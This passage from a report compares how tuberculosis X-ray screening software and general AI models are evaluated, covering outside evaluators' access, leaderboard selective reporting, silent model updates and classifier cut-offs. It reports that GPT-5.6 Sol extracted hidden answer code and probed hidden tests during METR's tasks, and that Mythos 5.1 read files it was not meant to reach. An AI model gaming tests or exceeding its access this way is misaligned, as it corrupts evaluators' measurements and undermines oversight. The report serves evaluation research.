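WHO could also save time by running its two stages of review at the same time. In 2025, it began a pilot for a new class of molecular tuberculosis tests, in which one team assesses the evidence for the class while another assesses individual products for prequalification. Makers of CAD software must still go through the two stages one after the other.

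### A standing evaluation centre

After comparing versions of CAD4TB and qXR in Dhaka, Qin and colleagues proposed that evaluators treat each new version as a new product. They called for an independent centre that could quickly test new versions on X-rays from different parts of the world. The South African team repeated the call in 2024 and wanted the centre to keep its published results up to date.

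Much of this already exists. The Stop TB Partnership keeps the Dhaka and South African images for future tests. According to Arentz and Ruhwald, FIND's platform holds almost 20,000 X-rays from five WHO regions, and developers cannot access the images. There is still no routine for testing every important update and publishing the result within weeks, as WHO's 2024 assessment was a single round.

*Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), an account of Médecins Sans Frontières' experience, reports more than 20 products on the market. If each had one major update a year, the centre would have to test a new version about every two and a half weeks. That is feasible if the images are already on its server, but not if every update needs 16,560 new patients.

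A stored library is less useful if it no longer resembles the people and equipment in current programmes. Many programmes now use ultraportable X-ray machines. Min and colleagues note that these produce poorer images than fixed machines and make it harder to position patients. They also found that CAD software is bad at identifying poor-quality images and may give them unreliable scores. Testing on a library of mostly good images from fixed machines would not reveal this problem.

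A central library also cannot show which threshold a programme should use. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* recommends adding a short local study to check that the chosen threshold reaches its target sensitivity. For programmes that cannot run one, a centre could at least report whether an update has raised or lowered scores across several populations.

### Wear on the library and who pays for it

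Reusing a library can gradually make its results less trustworthy, even if no vendor ever sees an image. Suppose a company submits ten versions that all have a true sensitivity of 90%, and advertises only the best result. If the versions' errors were independent, chance alone would raise the best result by an average of almost 3 percentage points with 257 cases, or about 1.7 points with 758. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the advertised result could still overstate the true sensitivity.

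Detailed feedback adds to the problem. If a centre reports that a version missed many cases among older women, the company can retrain its software on more X-rays of older women. This may improve the product, but repeating the process many times may also fit the software to peculiarities of the library.

A centre could limit the number of submissions, publish every result and give companies only summary figures. It could also replace part of the library each year. Replacing a fifth of 758 cases would take about 152 new ones. Finding them in a population where 2% have tuberculosis would mean testing about 7,600 people, and the Xpert tests alone would cost roughly $99,000. The centre would also need to keep working copies of older software versions and run them on the new images. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a change in accuracy came from the software or the library.

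FIND's use of images from published studies makes the library's origins easier to check, but it also creates a risk that the original researchers may have shared some images with a company before FIND received them. The Vietnamese team shared its data this way after its comparison. The centre would need a record of everyone who had held each set of images.

Governments have paid for much of the existing work. Canada funded the South African comparison, and Germany's research ministry supported FIND's data collection and platform through the state development bank KfW. Public money keeps evaluators independent of vendors, but grants usually end while vendors are still releasing new versions.

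Vendors could pay a flat fee for each test of their software, whatever the result, as long as they had no control over publication. The fee might keep small companies out, however. Buyers could share the cost instead. A 2% levy on a $2,500 annual licence would raise $50 a year per X-ray machine, so one year's levy on about 4,300 machines would cover the Xpert tests for one study of 16,560 people. Large donors could collect the levy, since they already negotiate prices for many countries.

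### When old evidence still applies

A new study of patients would be wasteful for updates that only fix a bug or change how a report looks. Under WHO's draft, a manufacturer must submit a table of every version mentioned in its evidence, with what changed, why, and how the manufacturer tested it. If a study used an earlier version, the manufacturer must explain why the later changes do not invalidate the results.

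Such a history would give WHO much of the information that researchers have asked companies to disclose. It does not have to reach users, because WHO decides whether companies submit it in confidence. However, the draft requires the instructions for users to cover anything relevant to safe use after a version change, which would surely include a new threshold.

Relying on the company's own explanation of an update is a weakness. The company may sincerely believe that a change to the algorithm is minor, but nobody can reliably predict from a description how retraining a neural network will affect its scores. Running both versions on the same X-rays is a better check. If an update is only cosmetic, every score should stay the same, and evaluators can confirm this without sputum results.

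If some scores change but none of 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays crosses the threshold, the true share that would cross it is probably below 0.1%. But if only 1% of people screened have tuberculosis, 0.1% of everyone screened could still include a tenth of the cases. The test set should therefore include many X-rays from people known to have the disease, especially those with scores near the threshold.

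### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve some updates before the company makes them, through what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a predetermined change control plan. WHO's draft refers manufacturers to the FDA's April 2023 draft guidance on these plans. The FDA published the final version in December 2024, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the company can make the changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

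For CAD software, a plan might allow the company to retrain the algorithm on more X-rays of healed scars. The protocol could require a test on 800 confirmed cases that the company had not used for training, and forbid release if sensitivity at the recommended threshold fell by more than 2 percentage points. It should also require the company to compare every update with the version the regulator originally approved, because small losses could otherwise add up, and to tell users about any shift in scores.

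Such a plan would suit gradual improvements better than major redesigns. The move from CAD4TB 6 to CAD4TB 7 changed scores so much that a regulator would have good reason to ask for a new application. A plan also leaves the company to test its own updates, unless the regulator requires it to use an outside library. A programme in Lesotho could not tell from approval in the United States whether its threshold still works after the update. The programme would need advance notice, the option to keep the old version for a while, and enough local X-rays to compare the two versions.

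## Who tests general AI models, with what access and how quickly

WHO and the researchers who compared products judged CAD software on one task, against laboratory results. General AI models perform thousands of tasks, and no organization has WHO's role in checking them. At the end of 2026, nonprofits, government institutes, academic researchers and companies that run leaderboards test these models. They differ in their access to the models and their rights to publish what they find.

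METR, one of the most active nonprofits, measures how much AI models can do without human help. Donations fund it, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page for August 2026. It therefore does not depend on developers for money, though they give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

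Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models with public money but rely on developers for early access. Academic researchers write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, but developers often run these on their own models and publish the scores. The best-known commercial leaderboard is LMArena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

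| Type of test | Who chooses the tests | Who runs the model | Who pays the evaluator | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, before release | METR | Developer | Donors | Non-public information |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Donors | Information in agreed categories |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | Confidential information |
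| Government institutes | Institute | Developer | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |
| Academic benchmarks | Researchers | Often the developer | Mostly grants | Its own poor scores |
| LMArena | Visitors | Developer | Investors and customers | Scores of unreleased models |

In the South African comparison of CAD products, the evaluators ran most of the software on their own server, and the vendors saw only four trial images. Most leading general models, by contrast, run on their developers' servers, and evaluators send each question through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. This arrangement is closer to the Vietnamese comparison, in which nine companies received the X-rays and sent back scores.

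Evaluators of general models have an advantage over evaluators of CAD products because anyone with an account can test a general model once it is on sale. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used public models to study how much AI could speed up AI research. By contrast, JLK and RadiSen kept their CAD products out of two comparisons by declining to take part.

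Evaluators can also copy the tuberculosis arrangement if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can run the model on their own computers, so the developer never receives the questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. Three were done without company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights.

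### What access costs in freedom to publish

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary. METR's understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

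The researchers who compared CAD products needed little from the vendors except working software, because they could calculate accuracy from the software's scores and sputum results. METR also wants to know whether a model hides its misbehaviour and whether the company would notice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers) and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. An evaluator that needs a company's confidential information has to accept some limits on what it publishes.

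Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, argues that evaluators need still more access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model just before release is not enough. A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, the risk depends partly on the developer's own controls, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind a recent breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

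None of these problems has a close equivalent in CAD software, which runs only when someone gives it an X-ray. The tuberculosis evaluators could test the software without examining its inner workings because clinics would use only the finished product.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

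Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives examples including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

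When Anthropic made the announcement, METR was already carrying out a large assessment there, under looser limits on redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

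Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas other researchers can check the South African CAD comparison by requesting its anonymised data and repeating the calculations.

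METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each assessor's access depends on the question it is studying.

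Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether models subvert controls in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind this behavior. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential.

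METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

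OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only by talking to employees. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but a company could also use it to keep a worried employee's accurate account out of the report.

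NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He also finds it plausible that the agreements meet a different commitment, the White House Accord, as OpenAI claims. In the accord, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

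### Government tests and the European Commission's powers

In 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each institute ran its own tests, and their joint report covers biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic released the model on 22 October and the report is dated 19 November, so people could use the model for four weeks before they could read the full results.

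Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access through an API or to the source code. It may evaluate a model to check that the developer is complying with the law, if the developer's documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

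WHO has no such power over makers of CAD software, who choose whether to apply for assessment. The Act lets the Commission investigate models, but does not require it to test every model or to compare competitors on the same questions. A buyer who wants to know which model is best for a particular job will still have to look elsewhere.

The law also affects tests that companies arrange themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that the company hires outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with EU and Californian rules. Even so, Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the document. It took most of the figures for competing models from their developers or from public leaderboards, so some of the differences in scores may be due to differences in test conditions. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference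 in October, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of evaluations in general that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if it has a better harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

### Keeping the questions secret

When an evaluator tests a hosted model, the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, as it can for cloud-based CAD software, but the evaluator cannot easily check whether the developer complies.

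The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, keeps two hidden sets of puzzles to limit leaks. It tests hosted models on a "semi-private" set, accepting some risk that those puzzles will leak. It keeps a fully private set for its competition, where entries run without an internet connection. The private set is the closest equivalent to a tuberculosis test library, but the foundation cannot use it on a hosted model without losing the protection of offline testing.

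Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has mostly public questions and a smaller private set for detecting models that have memorised the public ones. Models that can search the web might also find the answers online. Anthropic lists a "blocklist" for this test in its system card, presumably of pages that might contain them.

Evaluators can also write tests that are hard to cheat on even when the questions are public. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The scoring program repeats each attack with a different memory layout, so a memorised address does not work. This method suits tasks that a program can check, but it would not help with X-rays, because a company that has seen an image and its sputum result already knows the answer.

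Familiarity can still help a model when a test's format is public. Mythos 5.1 did very well on one of METR's tasks, a limited-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on two tests that required more judgement.

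Evaluators now have to hide the answers from the model as well as from its developer. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one METR task, and exploited a weakness in another task to get information about its hidden tests. This left METR without a reliable score for the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

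| How METR treated the model's cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Mythos 5.1 also used a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

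METR publishes confidentiality rules, which mainly protect developers. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who use code names. The tuberculosis evaluators, by contrast, mostly protected their test images from the vendors.

### Ten working days per model

External tests of general AI models are far faster than the main evaluations of CAD software, which took at least seven months. METR published results from at least five tests of unreleased models between June and November 2026.

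| Model | METR's summary published | Time for testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Unclear | Final version, and one without safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 10 working days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 10 working days | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear | Early version |

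METR therefore tested the final version in one case and an earlier one in another. Outside assessors have tested early versions before. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving them both early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

METR's (2026) summary on Mythos 5.2 covers observations it had made by 23 September, 47 days before the summary appeared. METR's other report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", but the summary's conclusions refer only to "Claude Mythos 5.2", so a reader could easily take them as results for the finished product.

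Even a test of the final version may not measure the product most customers use. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with extra safeguards. When the safeguards detect a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no better at such tasks than Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5.1 is better at hacking than any other model it had released. Testing without safeguards makes sense for judging the worst the model could do, but customers need results for the product on sale.

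METR could finish its work in 10 days partly because it did not measure everything itself. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, which METR supplemented with its own tests. A tuberculosis study done this way would rely mostly on the vendor's accuracy figures and check a few X-rays. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

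Speed also leaves little time to write harder tests, and a set of tasks that is hard enough now may be too easy six months later. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly in line with earlier trends, partly because of further information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

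Anthropic released models so often that slower studies would struggle to keep up. Opus 4.6 appeared on 5 February, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview followed on 7 April. Those two and the four Claude models in the table launched about 55 days apart on average, assuming METR's summaries of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 appeared on launch day. The true interval was shorter, because this count omits other models such as Opus 5. At one release every 55 days, a 42-month study, as long as the slowest part of the South African comparison, would span about 23 releases.

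Deeper reviews have fallen behind model releases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6 and came out on 12 March, five weeks after the model. METR's judgement that the models of 15 July may have crossed the early-warning threshold appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could include. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. This approach covers models that the public cannot use and does not require METR to keep up with each release, but customers cannot use it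 to find out whether last week's update changed the answers to their questions.

### Leaderboards and selective reporting

Developers can test several versions of a model on LMArena under code names before release and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Chance inflates the best score, as it does with repeated submissions to an X-ray library. If the 27 versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. The inflation should shrink as visitors vote on the released model.

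Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30%. Developers can use this data, which includes visitors' questions and votes, to learn what those visitors like. LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that a developer is not treated unfairly just because a competitor submits more tests. This answers the charge of favouritism, but the statistical problem remains whenever developers can hide their worse results.

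A model's rank can also depend heavily on which version is tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and changed its rules. The equivalent in the tuberculosis comparisons would be a company submitting one version of its software for evaluation and selling clinics another.

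A developer can also have privileged access to an academic-style benchmark. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

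The released o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This drop from the December result does not prove that OpenAI had misused its access, because the models were different, Epoch AI used an updated set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the earlier model more computing time.

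## Measuring what changes when a general AI model is updated

To measure the effect of an update, evaluators have to give the old and new versions the same questions under the same conditions. The two FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3 do not show what an update changed, because the model, the problems and possibly the computing time differed between the tests.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

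*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of GPT-4's decline came from a change in how it answered. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, but the June version usually gave only the answer, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

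The June version also called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). It was therefore right about nearly all the composite numbers but only about 2% of the primes. A test with only composite numbers would have given it an almost perfect score.

Overall accuracy can hide most of the changes. In a second arithmetic test, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed. A general model's answers can also change without an update. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

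### Changes under the same model name

Chen and colleagues could run both versions because OpenAI offered them as dated snapshots, copies that are supposed to stay the same. Providers also offer undated names, which they can switch to a newer version without telling customers. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

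*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how common unannounced changes are. It tracked 189 services for more than four months, sending each a tiny request every hour and recording the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. The figures for nine providers show 37 likely changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2.

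The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, but they tracked them for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per service per year. The method also cannot show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and it may detect harmless changes to the provider's servers.

It is less clear how often dated snapshots change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate an AI agent. In May 2026, the researchers found a strong link between the evaluator's preferences and the agent's in eight runs. In June, they measured a link of exactly zero in all eight. They concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the snapshot, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce exactly zero every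 time, and this is a single case.

A fixed snapshot can also become outdated. OpenAI's moderation model scores text and images for harmful content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the September 2024 version was still available in June 2026. The published accuracy figures for that version date from its release and do not cover newer datasets.

Providers eventually retire old versions of their models, after which customers can no longer test them. Customers should therefore save each version's answers to their test questions while it is still available. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers announce retirements but not always smaller changes to a hosted model, which customers may notice only after weeks of slightly worse answers.

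Silent changes also make official records less reliable. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a company's compliance documents may describe a model version that the provider has since replaced.

### Changes to prompts, tools and settings

A general model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. The provider may rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), add a tool such as web search, or tighten the safeguards. For example, if Anthropic changed which requests its safeguards redirect from Fable 5.1 to an older model, customers would get different answers even though Fable itself had not changed.

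A chatbot that can search the web can change its answers even when its model has not been updated. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how chatbots rated US presidential actions when asked repeatedly in the weeks before the November 2026 elections. Every chatbot's ratings differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the average difference was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Google's Gemini and three Anthropic set-ups, and 1.0 for Mistral, which had changed its system. The study could not separate the effects of model updates from those of news the chatbots had found online.

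Kaplan found that the reasoning setting can hide a change in a model's behaviour. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, even a version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. A customer who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore see problems that safety tests run with reasoning on had missed. But Kaplan caused the change deliberately, and only one of his two models could reason.

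### Safety classifiers with a fixed cut-off

The closest parallel to the threshold in tuberculosis screening software is the cut-off on a safety classifier, which scores requests or answers for signs of harm. The operator blocks or reviews everything that scores above the cut-off. If an update shifts the scores, the same cut-off gives different error rates.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal calculations instead of its text. They trained each probe on the old version of a language model and set the cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model but left the probe and cut-off unchanged. The table shows four of the 18 comparisons.

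| Language model update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat version | 17 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2, base model to chat version | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

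In the first comparison, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At these rates, a service that received a million harmless prompts would have flagged about 151,000 of them instead of 10,000. The multiples in the table differ slightly from the ratio of these two rates because they are averages over many random splits of the data.

In the last comparison, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before. The operator might still have welcomed the update, because users would have complained less about blocked requests. A tuberculosis programme can make the same mistake by welcoming an update that reduces referrals but also reduces the number of cases found.

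False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a check based on it would have missed all 11 of these changes. Eight of the 10 increases came from the first phase of the study, in which most updates turned a base model into a chat model, a larger change than most customers face. In the second phase, which tested updates to chat models, three of the nine comparisons showed large changes. Shire and Kim caution that the two phases also used different prompt formats, which may explain some of the difference.

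### Resetting a classifier's cut-off

An operator can reset a cut-off by running the updated system on stored harmless prompts and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim found that this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96% and 1.02%.

Shifting every cut-off by a fixed amount is less reliable. In the first phase, Shire and Kim found a clear change in false alarms in 120 of the layers they examined. A shift in the average score explained the change well in only 27% of these layers, but also accounting for the spread of scores raised this to 86%. Tuberculosis programmes face a similar problem because the right adjustment for the same update differs between countries.

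Vendors could convert each new version's raw scores to a fixed scale so that customers can keep their cut-offs. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) does this with a scale on which 0.3 always means that 1% of harmless items score higher and 0.5 means that 0.1% do. On card payments that Berlin had not used to set the scale, the 1% cut-off flagged 1.02% of legitimate payments. He tested only one fraud detector, so this does not show how well the method works over a series of updates.

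The method needs many harmless examples. Berlin's formula for the number of examples is n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target false-alarm rate and r is the acceptable relative error. A 1% rate accurate to within a quarter of its value needs 4/(0.25² × 0.01) = 6,400 examples, and a 0.1% rate needs 64,000 for the same relative accuracy. With 1,000 prompts, the number Shire and Kim used for each reset, a 1% rate could be off by about 63% of its value in either direction.

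An operator needs labelled harmful examples, rather than harmless ones, to measure how many harmful items the classifier now misses, just as a tuberculosis programme needs people with confirmed disease to measure sensitivity. OpenAI tells users of its moderation model that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. The warning is useful, but customers have to find the labelled examples themselves.

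### When the judge changes

Judge models, which grade other models' answers, can cause harder problems. Users may accept only answers above a certain score or choose the best-scoring 30%. A new judge may score answers differently in ways that no cut-off can correct.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals.

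| Judge update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

Running the same judge twice changes some of the selections even without an update. Zhang and Yang estimate that the updates added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. By their estimate, most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral was noise between runs, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the update.

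The new version of Gemma gave much lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones. These changes partly offset each other, so its average score changed little. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no cut-off could separate them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and in a separate test on code reviews it still distinguished good work from bad.

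Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 gradings of items of known quality before using it. They recommend rejecting the judge if more than half the scores are identical or if it barely separates good items from bad. If the order of the items has changed more than it does between repeat runs, they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old judge. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, a new cut-off may be enough. They chose these rules after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two other pairs of judges.

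One update was OpenAI's from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which changed the model used as the judge. On 48 test items, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and changed 12.5% of the decisions at the cut-off. On the larger set, it was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations and changed 33% of the decisions. Recalibrating the scores reduced the share of changed decisions to 19%. The 48-item check correctly showed that the scores needed adjusting, but it underestimated how many decisions would change.

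Not every update makes a measurable difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges in 18 tests of accuracy. After correction for the number of tests, only two changes were significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the nine comparisons of successive MiniMax releases was significant. But one of the four datasets had only 419 questions. If 20% of verdicts switched between right and wrong, the margin of error there would be about 4 percentage points, so the study could have missed small improvements.

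If an evaluator updates the judge and the tested model at the same time, a change in the results could come from either. *Who Drifted* (2026) is about telling these two causes apart. A simple method is to have the old and new judges each grade the answers of both the old and new models. Suppose the old judge gives the old model 70 points and the new model 74, while the new judge gives them 62 and 66. Both judges show the model improving by 4 points, and the new judge is 8 points stricter. An evaluator who had only the old judge's score for the old model and the new judge's score for the new model would report a decline from 70 to 66.

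Keeping the old judge avoids this confusion for a while. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it grades both versions, provided the biases affect both equally. This assumption may fail as models improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from today's models have trouble grading those from later models.

### A bridging test

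A customer or outside evaluator can measure the effect of an update with a bridging test, which gives the old and new versions the same hidden questions. It has six steps:

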